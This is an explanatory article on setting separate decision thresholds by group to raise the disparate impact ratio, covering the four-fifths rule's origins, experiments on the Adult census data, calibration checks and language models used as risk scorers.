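# Setting different decision thresholds for different groups to reduce disparate impact

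## Scores, thresholds and the disparate impact ratio

Group-specific thresholds change who an automated decision system approves without changing its model. Banks, employers and other institutions use classifiers, programs that learn from past cases, to sort people into two classes, such as lend or refuse, or interview or reject. One group is often approved at a much lower rate than another. An institution can narrow that gap by setting different cut-offs for the two groups on the same scale. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, called this "positive discrimination" when it lowers the cut-off for the disadvantaged group. A common measure of the gap is the ratio of the two groups' approval rates, and a common benchmark for that ratio is 0.8, which comes from American employment regulation of the 1970s.

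### From a person's data to a decision

A bank deciding on loan applications has records of past borrowers' income, occupation, working hours and debts, and of whether each borrower repaid. A training procedure uses these records to fit a formula that links the other items to repayment. In logistic regression, one of four kinds of model that Besse and colleagues tried, the formula multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a total z. It converts z into a number between 0 and 1 by calculating 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). An applicant with a total of 0.4 gets 0.60, and one with a total of −1 gets 0.27. A decision tree instead uses a series of yes/no questions to place the applicant among similar past borrowers, and the number is the share of those borrowers who repaid. With either model, the number is the applicant's *score*.

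A score is not yet a decision. The bank also needs a *threshold*, often 0.5, and it approves everyone whose score is at or above it. The threshold sits outside the model, so the bank can move it in an afternoon without retraining anything. Lowering it turns some refusals into approvals and takes nobody's approval away. (It is tempting to read a score of 0.60 as a 60% chance of repayment. Some models earn that reading and others don't.)

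Now suppose that 300 people apply, 100 from a disadvantaged group and 200 from an advantaged one. Besse and colleagues write S=0 for the disadvantaged group and S=1 for the advantaged one, where S stands for the sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnic origin. The bank applies a threshold of 0.5 to everybody. These invented counts show the result:

| | S=0 | S=1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 24 | 96 |
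| Would repay, refused | 16 | 24 |
| Would default, approved | 6 | 24 |
| Would default, refused | 54 | 56 |
| All applicants | 100 | 200 |

A real bank could not fill in this table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. That is one reason why researchers like data sets that record the true outcome for everyone. With such data, five rates describe what happened:

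| Rate | Calculation | S=0 | S=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | all who would repay ÷ all applicants | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Selection rate | all approved ÷ all applicants | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| True positive rate | approved who would repay ÷ all who would repay | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | approved who would default ÷ all who would default | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Precision | approved who would repay ÷ all approved | 0.80 | 0.80 |

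The base rate is a property of the applicants, while the other four figures depend on where the bank sets its threshold. Precision is the same in both groups, with four in five borrowers repaying, so a manager who looked only at the loans the bank made would notice nothing odd. But of the applicants who would have repaid, the bank turned away 40% in the disadvantaged group and 20% in the advantaged one.

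### The ratio

The disparate impact ratio compares the two selection rates, r0 for the disadvantaged group and r1 for the advantaged one:

disparate impact ratio = P(yes | S=0) / P(yes | S=1) = r0 / r1

P(yes | S=0) is the probability of a yes for a member of the disadvantaged group. For the bank, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50, so an applicant from the disadvantaged group is half as likely to get a loan as one from the other group. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates, and a lower ratio means a wider gap.

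Besse and colleagues apply the same formula to the true outcomes, using base rates in place of selection rates. For this bank, the result is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. A model that made no mistakes would approve exactly the people who would repay, so its ratio would also be 0.67. Better prediction alone would therefore never bring the bank to equal rates, or even to a ratio of 0.8. But the bank's actual ratio is 0.50, which means that its decisions widen a gap that was already in the data. Besse and colleagues treat the ratio for the true outcomes as the minimum acceptable ratio for a model's decisions.

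The recorded outcomes treated as "true" can reflect past discrimination. If the outcome is a high salary and employers have underpaid one group for decades, the disparate impact ratio for those outcomes also reflects that underpayment.

Watkins and Chen (2024) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that the ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. Suppose a lender approves 98% of one group and 99% of the other. The ratio of approval rates is 0.99, which looks almost equal. But the refusal rates are 2% and 1%, so members of the first group are twice as likely to be refused. The convention is to count the outcome that people want.

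When a group is small, a few decisions can change the ratio noticeably. Three more approvals among the bank's 100 disadvantaged applicants would raise it from 0.50 to 0.55. Besse and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval for each ratio.

### Where 0.8 comes from

Besse and colleagues trace the 0.8 figure to California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971. The earliest mention Watkins and Chen found is in California guidance from 1972, which would fit a rule that the commission's advisers worked out in one year and published in the next. Watkins and Chen found no official document explaining why the number is 0.8, but they cite a recollection from the drafters' meeting that one camp wanted 70%, another wanted 90%, and they settled on 80%. The drafters would have preferred a proper statistical test as the main step, but they knew that the consultants who had to enforce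 the guidelines could not run one. The 80% test required only simple division, and if an employer passed it, nobody needed to go on to the statistics.

A federal office that oversaw government contractors adopted the *four-fifths rule* in a 1974 memo. In 1978, a group of agencies led by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which made the rule federal guidance for hiring and promotion. Under the Guidelines, the agencies compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate. They generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of "adverse impact".

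The text allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. The agencies described the rule as a "rule of thumb" for directing their attention to serious discrepancies. Watkins and Chen cite an estimate, made at the time, of up to 80,000 investigations a year.

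The Guidelines' future is in doubt. The Justice Department called them unlawful in a June 2026 opinion, as the US Office of Personnel Management (2026) noted when it removed them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) brought the four-fifths rule into machine learning. It defines a data set as having disparate impact if the ratio of the two groups' rates of positive outcomes is 0.8 or less. This gave computer scientists something they could calculate and optimise, but it removed most of the room for judgement that the Guidelines had left. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their definition ignores statistical significance. They also put the majority group's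 rate in the denominator, where the Guidelines use the rate of the group with the highest rate. These are usually the same group, but an auditor should check before calculating the ratio.

### One name for a number and a legal doctrine

Raghavan and Kim (2026) observe in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that many computer scientists who try to build fair models now cite the four-fifths rule as a measure of legal compliance. Software has contributed to this practice. Watkins and Chen looked at seven toolkits for measuring bias and found the rule's ratio, or something close to it, under several names: "disparate impact ratio" in IBM's AI Fairness 360, "adverse impact ratio" in two commercial products, and "selection rate ratio" in Microsoft's Fairlearn. Fairlearn was the only one of the seven that did not suggest a threshold of 80%.

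In American law, disparate impact is a doctrine about when a practice that looks neutral is illegal. It goes back to the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, about a company that required high school diplomas and intelligence test scores for certain jobs. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes how such a case proceeds in employment law. The plaintiff must show that selection rates differ disproportionately between groups. The employer can then offer a business justification for the practice. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would have met the employer's aims with less discrimination.

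The ratio is relevant only to the first step of that argument, and even there courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, according to Watkins and Chen. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 might win by showing a good justification, while one with a ratio above 0.8 might still lose. Watkins and Chen cite a federal case in which the court held that satisfying the four-fifths rule was not a sufficient defence. The *disparate impact ratio* is a number, whereas *disparate-impact liability* is legal responsibility for a neutral practice that falls harder on one group. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Anyone who sets thresholds by group has to consider disparate treatment too, because the method improves the ratio by taking group membership into account.

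### Why deleting the group column may not help

A simpler approach is to remove group membership from the data so that the model cannot use it. Besse and colleagues test this on census data and class it among the "naive approaches". However, other variables can carry the same information.

Suppose that four in five members of the disadvantaged group live in the east of a city, and four in five members of the advantaged group live in the west. A bank that has no record of anyone's group, but lends to everyone with a western address and no one else, will approve 20% of the disadvantaged group and 80% of the advantaged one. Its disparate impact ratio is 0.25. The address is a *proxy variable*, a variable that stands in for another, in this case group membership. Duke Power's requirements worked similarly, because diplomas and test scores were correlated with race.

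A proxy like that address is easy to spot and delete. More often, information about group membership is spread over many variables, such as occupation, working hours and marital status, each of which reveals little on its own. Some of them also help predict repayment, so the bank would lose accuracy by deleting them all.

Feldman and colleagues made the connection between proxies and the ratio exact. Their method is to guess each person's group from the decision that person received. For the applicants in the table above, this means guessing "advantaged" if the bank approved the loan and "disadvantaged" if it refused. The guess is wrong for the 30% of disadvantaged applicants who got a loan and the 40% of advantaged applicants who did not. The average of these two error rates, which Feldman and colleagues call the balanced error rate, is 35%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. So the decisions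 partly predict group membership, and if the bank's model had no group column, its other inputs must have supplied that information.

In general the balanced error rate of this guess is (r0 + 1 − r1) / 2. At the 0.8 line, r1 equals r0 / 0.8, and the expression becomes 1/2 − r0/8. With r0 at 0.30, that is 46.25%. So even if the remaining variables predict group membership only a little better than a coin toss, a decision rule based on them can have a ratio of 0.8 or lower. The proof shows only that some such rule exists, and the bank's own rule may be a different one. Feldman and colleagues also conclude that if no method can predict the group that well from the remaining variables, no rule that uses only those variables can produce the disparity.

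### A threshold for each group

Setting thresholds by group leaves the proxies in place and corrects for their effect after the model has scored the applicants. The bank keeps the same model and scores but replaces its single threshold with two: t0 for the disadvantaged group and t1 for the advantaged one. If t1 stays at 0.5 and t0 drops to 0.4, a disadvantaged applicant with a score of 0.45 gets the loan, and an advantaged applicant with the same score does not. The order of applicants within each group does not change. To reach a ratio of 0.8 while still approving 60% of the advantaged group, the bank in the example would have to approve 48 of its 100 disadvantaged applicants, up from 30. The 18 additional loans would go to the highest scorers among those it had refused. Besse and colleagues present this alongside another strategy, training a separate model for each group. Group-specific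 thresholds require only one model, and its inputs need not include the applicant's group, but the bank must know the group when it makes the decision.

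## What the method did on the Adult income data

Besse and colleagues compared group-specific thresholds with three other remedies on the Adult data set, which holds records of about 48,000 people from a 1994 US census survey. Each record lists 14 attributes of a person, such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Besse and colleagues trained models to predict this last item and treated a prediction of high income as a bank's approval of a loan, although nobody in the data set had applied for one. The models work much as credit scoring does, but they predict income rather than repayment. The data set gives the true income outcome for everyone.

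### How the study worked

To clean the raw file, Besse and colleagues removed missing and inconsistent entries, merged rare categories and reduced ethnic origin to two values, Caucasian and non-Caucasian. They also deleted columns that largely repeated others, such as "relationship", where an entry of "husband" or "wife" reveals the person's gender.

They then trained a logistic regression, a decision tree limited to five questions in a row, a neural network and a gradient boosting model. Gradient boosting, which builds many small trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones, predicted income best. The neural network did worst, so they left it out of later tests.

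They used 10-fold cross-validation for every test. They divided the people into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served once as the test set. Box plots show the spread of the ten values for each measure, but the study doesn't print the numbers. Garivier (2021), in *Which paths to achieve fairness in algorithmic decisions?*, worked from Philippe Besse's public code for the same data and printed the results of a logistic regression on a single test set of 8,943 people.

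### The models widened the gender gap

In the true outcomes, the disparate impact ratio is 0.36 for gender and 0.60 for ethnic origin, with narrow confidence intervals around both. The study doesn't state the base rates behind the gender figure, but they follow from other numbers in it. About 24% of the people are high earners, and the file has 16,192 women and 32,650 men. If b is the share of men who are high earners, the share of women is 0.36b, and

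(32,650 × b + 16,192 × 0.36b) / 48,842 = 0.24

This gives b ≈ 0.30, so about 30% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000. Besse (2022), in *Conformité Européenne des Systèmes d'IA*, reported similar shares, 31.5% and 11.6%, for a cleaned sample of 45,000.

All four models had a lower ratio for gender than the true outcomes did, and all but the decision tree had a lower ratio for ethnic origin. Garivier's logistic regression predicted a high income for 195 of 2,897 women (6.7%) and 1,644 of 6,046 men (27.2%), a gender ratio of 0.248. It predicted too few high earners in both groups, by roughly a tenth for men and nearly 40% for women. Because only one woman in nine had a high income, even many of those who did scored below the threshold of 0.5.

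Besse and colleagues checked one other possible cause, that the training data had twice as many men as women. They repeated the test with 16,192 randomly chosen men, and the results were very similar.

Not every model widens the gap. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, had a ratio of 0.375 in Garivier's slides and 0.36 in Besse's 2022 rerun, about the same as in the data. It was also more accurate than logistic regression in both. Besse and colleagues had left random forests out because they expected equivalent results from gradient boosting. An institution that finds a low ratio should therefore try another kind of model before it changes the thresholds.

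### Four remedies

From this point Besse and colleagues worked only with gender, and with logistic regression, the decision tree and gradient boosting. They did not try the remedies on ethnic origin. Garivier's figures for logistic regression follow the same sequence:

| Remedy | Ratio | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.248 | 16.50% |
| Drop the gender variable | 0.269 | 16.50% |
| Make decisions pass the gender-swap test | 0.277 | 16.45% |
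| Train a separate model for each gender | 0.324 | 16.38% |
| Lower the women's threshold to 0.4 | 0.334 | 16.55% |
| Lower the women's threshold to 0.15 | 0.863 | 18.57% |

(One of Garivier's slides gives 16.27% as the error rate with no remedy, but the test set there has a different number of high earners. The 16.50% comes from the same test set as the remedies.)

Besse and colleagues say that European data protection rules recommend dropping the gender variable. In their tests, doing so barely changed the ratio or the accuracy. Garivier's output helps to explain why. It lists how much each variable improved the fit of the logistic regression as the software added the variables one at a time. Marital status accounted for about 41% of the total improvement. Gender, which was added after age, education, marital status, occupation and ethnic origin, accounted for about a third of one percent,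 because the model already had nearly all the information that gender provides about income.

In France, investigators look for discrimination by "testing", which means submitting two applications that differ only in a protected trait and comparing the answers. French courts have accepted such evidence since 2006, according to Besse and colleagues. An auditor can test an algorithm the same way by changing a person's gender entry and running the model again. Besse and colleagues built a classifier that always passes this test. It makes two predictions for each person, one as a man and one as a woman, and keeps the more favourable one. The result can't depend on the gender entry, but the disparate impact ratio hardly changed.

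Garivier's counts show that the sex entry itself mattered little. Of the 2,702 women the logistic regression refused, it would have approved 23 if they had been recorded as men. Of the 1,644 men it approved, it would have refused 155 if they had been recorded as women. Giving everyone the better of the two decisions raises the number of women approved from 195 to 218, or 7.5% of women, while the men's rate stays at 27.2%. Changing a woman's entry to "male" leaves her job, hours and marital status the same. So a model can give each person the same decision whichever sex is recorded and still approve men at more than three times the rate of women.

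**Training a separate model for each gender** raised the ratio for all three models and barely changed their accuracy. The gain was larger for logistic regression and the decision tree than for gradient boosting. A single logistic regression gives each input, such as years of education, the same weight for women and men, while separate regressions can weight it differently. Gradient boosting already picks up such differences, so splitting the data helps it less. Garivier's ratio of 0.324 is still below the 0.36 in the true outcomes, and Besse and colleagues conclude that separate models reduce the problem without solving it.

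To set a threshold for each gender, Besse and colleagues trained one model on everyone and kept the men's threshold at 0.5. Wherever the ratio was below 0.8, a program adjusted the women's threshold on the training data until the ratio was close to 0.8. They then applied the same model and thresholds to the test data. Of the four remedies, only this one brought the ratio to about 0.8, an effect they call "spectacular".

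The threshold may have to fall a long way. In Garivier's example, lowering it to 0.4 adds only 68 women to the original 195, because few women scored between 0.4 and 0.5. At 0.15, the number rises to 680 and the ratio to 0.863.

Besse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy reasonable, while Garivier writes that performance is "significantly deteriorated" and that this kind of affirmative action is "a questionable choice". In Garivier's figures, the loss is about two extra errors per hundred people. Some loss was unavoidable, since even perfect predictions would have left the ratio at 0.36.

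In the 2020 version of their abstract, Besse and colleagues wrote that some intuitive methods "are ineffective". In the version published in *The American Statistician* in 2022, they wrote that these methods are ineffective "with respect to the statistical parity criterion", meaning equal selection rates. The narrower claim is fairer to the first three remedies, because a law that forbids a lender to use gender may have aims other than equal rates, and this experiment measured only the rates and the errors.

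### What was "more than half"?

When Besse and colleagues tested the threshold method, "more than half of the predictions that should have been false" for women came out true. They warn that this increase in false positives could be very harmful to the decision maker, because false positives are usually the most important type of error.

Taken literally, the sentence means that the method selected more than half of the women who did not earn $50,000, a false positive rate above 50%. The study's figures make this close to impossible. Of every 1,000 women, about 110 are high earners and 890 are not. A false positive rate above 50% would mean wrongly selecting at least 445 of the 890, so the women's selection rate would be at least 44.5%. For the ratio to be 0.8, the men's selection rate would have to be at least about 56%. But the men's threshold stayed at 0.5, only 30% of men are high earners,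 and Garivier's logistic regression selected 27% of men.

If 27% to 30% of men are approved, a ratio of 0.8 requires approving 22% to 24% of women, or 220 to 240 of the 1,000. Even if every one of those approvals were a mistake, the false positive rate for women would be at most 240 / 890, or 27%.

The more likely meaning is that more than half of the women *given a yes* were not high earners, or in other words that precision fell below 50%. The arithmetic fits this reading. If 240 women get a yes and the data contain only 110 high-earning women, at least 130 of the approvals, or 54%, must be wrong. With 220 approvals, at least half must be wrong, and the share would be exactly half only if the model found every high-earning woman in the data.

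Garivier's figures allow a more direct check. Lowering the women's threshold to 0.15 added 485 approvals, and the number of errors in the whole test set rose from 1,476 to 1,661. Each added approval either corrects an error, if the woman is a high earner, or creates one. So the wrong approvals outnumber the right ones by 185, and together they make 485:

wrong − right = 185
wrong + right = 485

Of the 485 added approvals, 335 were wrong and 150 were right. If at least six of the original 195 approvals were also wrong, more than half of the 680 women approved were not high earners. The ratio in this example is a little above 0.8, so that share would be slightly different in the study's own tests.

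The false positive rate still rises sharply. Those 335 mistakes alone amount to about 13% of the women who were not high earners, whereas Besse found a rate of 1.6% with a small decision tree and a threshold of 0.5 for everyone. So perhaps one low-earning woman in seven is approved after the change, compared with more than one in two on the literal reading. Even on the correct reading, most of the bank's approvals of women would go to people below the income line. A better model would not fix this, because with base rates of 11% and 30%, even a perfect ranking of the women would leave about half of their approvals wrong at a ratio of 0.8.

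Besse's 2022 rerun dropped the target of 0.8 for the disparate impact ratio. With the threshold at 0.5 for everyone, the decision tree wrongly predicted a high income for 8.1% of low-earning men, five times the rate for low-earning women. Besse argued that a bank using the tree would be taking more risk for men's benefit, even though its predictions were wrong more often for men (17%, against 7.9% for women). To correct this, Besse trained a separate model for each gender and lowered the women's threshold until the two false positive rates were similar, which took a threshold of 0.2 with the tree and 0.3 with random forests. The disparate impact ratio also improved as a by-product.

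### An old file with a high cut-off

These results come from one unusual data set. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker of the computer company Silicon Graphics donated it in 1996 to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection. They meant it as a general benchmark for learning algorithms. Fairness researchers later adopted it, partly because it includes sex and race, and by 2021 more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used it.

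That count comes from *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021). The file's documentation gave the source of the records only as the "1994 Census database". Ding and colleagues traced them to an annual supplement of the Current Population Survey by matching the columns one at a time against more than 400 candidates. They then rebuilt a slightly larger version, with 49,531 people, that gives each person's income in dollars, so they could change the $50,000 income cutoff and see the effect.

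The $50,000 threshold was high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000. It fell at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that predicted an income below $50,000 for every woman would be right about 89% of the time. An ordinary logistic regression on Adult is 85% accurate overall, but 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for Black people. This reverses the common pattern, in which models do worse on historically disadvantaged groups. Because so few women in the data earned more than $50,000, a model can be highly accurate for women and still fail to identify those who did.

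Ding and colleagues moved the income cutoff in steps from $6,000 to about $70,000 and applied three methods for equalising selection rates. One of them adjusts each group's threshold after training, as Besse and colleagues did, but aims for equal rates rather than a ratio of 0.8. All three methods reduced accuracy considerably more with the cutoff near $25,000 than with it near $50,000. So the accuracy loss that the 2020 study called "reasonable" depends partly on the $50,000 cutoff, which Kohavi and Becker chose in the 1990s for other purposes.

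Another oddity of the sample is that two-thirds of the people in it are men. Besse noticed that the women are more likely than the men to have children and no partner, and wondered whether the survey had mainly reached heads of households. If so, the gender gap in the sample differs slightly from the gap in the population.

To replace the Adult data, Ding and colleagues offered five prediction tasks built from the American Community Survey, a much larger census dataset, and a software package called folktables. The tasks cover income, employment, public health insurance, commuting time and whether a person has moved house. They are available for every state and each year from 2014 to 2018. The income task for 2018 has about 1.66 million people, and users can choose the income cutoff.

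Threshold adjustment also works on the new income data, but the loss of accuracy varies from place to place. Nationally, it reduced the gap in selection rates between white and Black people from 17.7 percentage points to 0.3, while accuracy fell from 81.7% to 79.2%. When Ding and colleagues equalised the rates in each state separately, accuracy fell by less than one point in some states and nearly five in others, a range no one could have predicted from a single figure on Adult.

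Researchers still use the old Adult data. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found it in 48 studies, more than any other data set, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) describes it as arguably the most studied benchmark in machine learning. Some researchers now use both the old and new data. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) sets the income cutoff at $50,000 in both, while *Where to Intervene?* (2026) moves the cutoff in the newer data to the median, about $38,000.

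## Checking what a score of 0.5 means

The usual threshold of 0.5 makes sense if each score is the person's true chance of a positive outcome and if false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Often neither condition holds, so an institution should check both before it gives any group its own threshold. Lowering the threshold for one group corrects for the model's error if that group's scores are too low, but it is a deliberate preference for the group if the scores are right.

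### Where 0.5 comes from

Suppose an applicant has a probability p of repaying a loan. Approving the loan is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and refusing it is a mistake with probability p. Approval is less likely to be wrong when p is above 0.5, so a bank minimises its expected number of errors by approving every applicant above 0.5 and refusing the rest. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) gives the same rule for binary classifiers in general.

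For most institutions, though, one kind of mistake costs more than the other. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (a loan that goes bad) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (a good loan the bank didn't make). Then the expected costs are:

cost of approving = (1 − p) × C_FP
cost of refusing = p × C_FN

Approving is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Solving for p gives the threshold:

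threshold = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns, the threshold for lending is a 0.5 probability of repayment. If it loses three times as much, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 75% chance of repaying. On average, the 75 good loans earn 75 units and the 25 bad ones lose 75, so the bank breaks even. With 100 applicants at 50%, it would earn 50 and lose 150. An employer deciding whom to interview may need a threshold below 0.5. If missing a good candidate is four times as bad as wasting an interview, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

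### When a score is a probability

The formula works only if p really is a probability. A score is *calibrated* if, for every value s, a share s of the people with that score turn out positive:

P(positive | score = s) = s

Among people scored 0.7, about 70% should repay. *Group calibration* requires the same within each group:

P(positive | score = s, group = a) = s

A calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. Cruz and colleagues point out that a model that gives everyone the base rate as a score is perfectly calibrated, although it can't tell any two people apart. Even when scores are calibrated within each group, a single threshold generally gives the groups different precision, as Benger and Ligett (2026) note in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*.

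A calibrated model can also predict far fewer positives than there are. If 100 women each score 0.3 and 30 of them earn a high income, the scores are calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 selects none of the women. So the shortfall of nearly 40% in predicted high earners among women in the Adult data doesn't by itself show that their scores were too low.

The usual summary measure is *expected calibration error*. An auditor sorts people into bins by score, often ten, and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share who turned out positive. The error is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of people in each bin. A value of 0.05 means scores are off by about five percentage points on average. Because the average covers the whole scale, a model can have a low error and still be wrong near 0.5, especially if most people score close to zero.

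### Training on rebalanced data

When positive outcomes are rare, developers often rebalance the training data until half the cases are positive, so the model learns from data with a higher positive rate than the real population. They may delete negative cases (undersampling), duplicate positive ones, or create artificial positives by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE).

The Adult data have about 24 high earners for every 76 other people, so balancing the classes multiplies everyone's odds of being a high earner by 76/24, or about 3.2. A model that fits the balanced data perfectly gives a score of 0.5 to someone whose true chance of being a high earner is 24%, and 0.76 to someone whose true chance is 50%. A threshold of 0.5 on that model is therefore equivalent to a threshold of 0.24 on the true chance, even though it looks neutral.

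Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested how resampling affects calibration in random forests and gradient boosting. On 8,000 records from the Adult data set, undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.022 to 0.123, while SMOTE raised it only to 0.024. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, rebalanced ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients in all. In one, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, so balancing should multiply the predicted odds by 24, which adds 3.18 to the log-odds (the total z in a logistic regression). For a gradient boosting model, Andersen and colleagues measured log-odds that were too high by 3.27 after duplication and 3.42 after undersampling. The model still ranked patients as well as before, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

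Andersen and colleagues advise training on the original data and moving the threshold instead of resampling. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reaches the same view, because tuning the threshold has the same effect on decisions as resampling and leaves the probabilities unchanged. None of the 71 empirical studies in that review reported a calibration measure. An auditor should therefore ask how the developers prepared the training data. If they undersampled, a formula can convert the scores back. Liu found that the formula doesn't work for SMOTE, because the artificial cases change more than the class proportions.

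### Overconfident models and new populations

An overconfident model gives scores too close to 0 or 1. If it does so evenly on both sides, scoring a true 60% chance as 0.8 and a true 40% chance as 0.2, then 0.5 still means 50%. But a bank that lowers its threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, expecting to approve everyone with at least a 20% chance of repaying, would approve only people with at least a 40% chance.

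Gradient boosting, the best predictor in the 2020 study, is prone to miscalibration. Across Liu's five data sets, its average calibration error was 0.082, against 0.023 for random forests, and the error grew with the number of boosting rounds. With enough data the problem can evidently disappear, although Liu considers it inherent to the algorithm. None of Liu's data sets had more than 8,000 records, while Cruz and colleagues trained a boosting model on 1.5 million census records and its calibration error rounded to zero.

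The training objective also affects calibration. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit-risk model trained with focal loss, which gives extra weight to hard cases. The model's calibration error was 0.117, more than twice the limit its developers had set. Its scores were consistently off below about 0.3, where most applications fell, and erratic above that.

A model that is well calibrated on one population can be poorly calibrated on another. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that when a model trained on one American health survey was applied to another, only 40% to 45% of the people it scored above 0.5 had diabetes.

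### Language models as scorers

A language model can score a person from a written description without training on past cases. Cruz and colleagues tried this with 17 models, asking whether census respondents earned more than $50,000. Most of the models ranked people better than a logistic regression did, but their calibration errors ranged from 0.14 to 0.63, compared with 0.03 for the regression. The error depended heavily on the wording of the question, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.24 to 0.05 when the prompt asked for a probability instead of a choice between two answers.

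*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 31 data sets. The median error was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for a small Llama model. On many data sets, the scores were either too high or too low along the entire scale. The models' scores often reflected which features mattered but not how common the outcome was.

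Those models are now old, but *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer ones on simulated cases whose true probabilities can be calculated exactly, including companies that might default on their debts. No model was best at everything. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities on simulated peer reviews, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest on credit risk. Showing a model past cases with their outcomes did not reliably improve its estimates. On peer reviews, 50 examples roughly doubled the error of GPT-5.6 Luna, from 0.20 to 0.41 on a scale where an estimate of 80% has an error of 0.22 if the true probability is 50%.

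*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested this more directly in hiring. It had several language models score résumés from 0 to 100 and, separately, give yes/no advice. The cut-off that best matched each model's advice ranged from 53 to 73. An employer with a fixed cut-off of 60 would therefore be stricter than one model's advice and more lenient than another's, and switching supplier could by itself change the employer's selection rates.

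For some models, the meaning of a score also depended on race. Cruz and colleagues found the largest gaps in Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, which scored Black people on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower, respectively, than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. None of the other 15 models showed such a striking gap, and some scored Black people higher.

### Right on average, wrong for each group

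A conventional model can have the same fault even if it never uses group membership. Suppose that a bank's group-blind model gives these scores to applicants near the threshold, with 100 disadvantaged and 200 advantaged applicants at each score. The percentages, which are invented, show how many would repay:

| Score | S=0 | S=1 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 50% | 35% | 40% |
| 0.45 | 55% | 40% | 45% |
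| 0.50 | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 65% | 50% | 55% |

A score of 0.50 means a 60% chance for the disadvantaged group and a 45% chance for the advantaged one. An auditor who pooled the two groups would miss this difference, because the last column matches the scores perfectly.

Now the bank lowers t0 from 0.50 to 0.45. It approves another 100 disadvantaged applicants, of whom 55 repay and 45 default. Refusing them would have caused 55 errors and approving them causes 45, so the bank makes ten fewer errors and also narrows the gap in selection rates. It could also raise t1 to 0.55, which would turn away 200 advantaged applicants, 110 of whom would have defaulted, and remove another 20 errors.

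A score of 0.5 can correspond to different outcome rates in different groups when people with the same recorded data have different outcomes depending on their group. A group-blind model can only give these people the same score, based on their average outcome. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) tested for this in census data on income and health insurance, by race and ethnicity. Where people with the same inputs had different outcomes depending on their group, group-blind models were miscalibrated for the groups, and adding group membership as an input corrected the miscalibration.

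The correction doesn't always favour the disadvantaged group. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lending platform. The lender withheld its own risk score, so they trained a group-blind model on the same inputs. It slightly overestimated women's risk of default but clearly underestimated that of Black borrowers. Profits fitted this picture, with annual returns of 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. (The audit had to infer race and gender from names and other data, which blurs the comparison.)

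When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to the model, the scores matched the outcomes for every group. Under the new scores, approvals would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women, narrowing the gender gap, and fall by 3 points for Black applicants, widening the racial gap. Coots and colleagues add that American fair lending law forbids lenders from using such a model.

Unequal error rates are not evidence of miscalibration. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate three reasons why a model might make more errors for one group: the type of model suits that group badly, the training sample is too small or varied, or the inputs are less predictive of that group's outcomes. In the third case, even the best possible model makes more errors for that group, and only new information about its members will help.

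### Correcting a score or preferring a group

If the scores in the table had been right for both groups, only 45 of the 100 disadvantaged applicants at 0.45 would repay. Lowering t0 would then add 45 good loans and 55 bad ones, so errors would *rise* by ten. This is positive discrimination, because the bank knows that these applicants are less likely to repay than the people it normally approves and accepts them to reduce the gap. Doing so doesn't improve prediction, but there may be other good reasons for it. For example, the recorded outcomes may be unfair.

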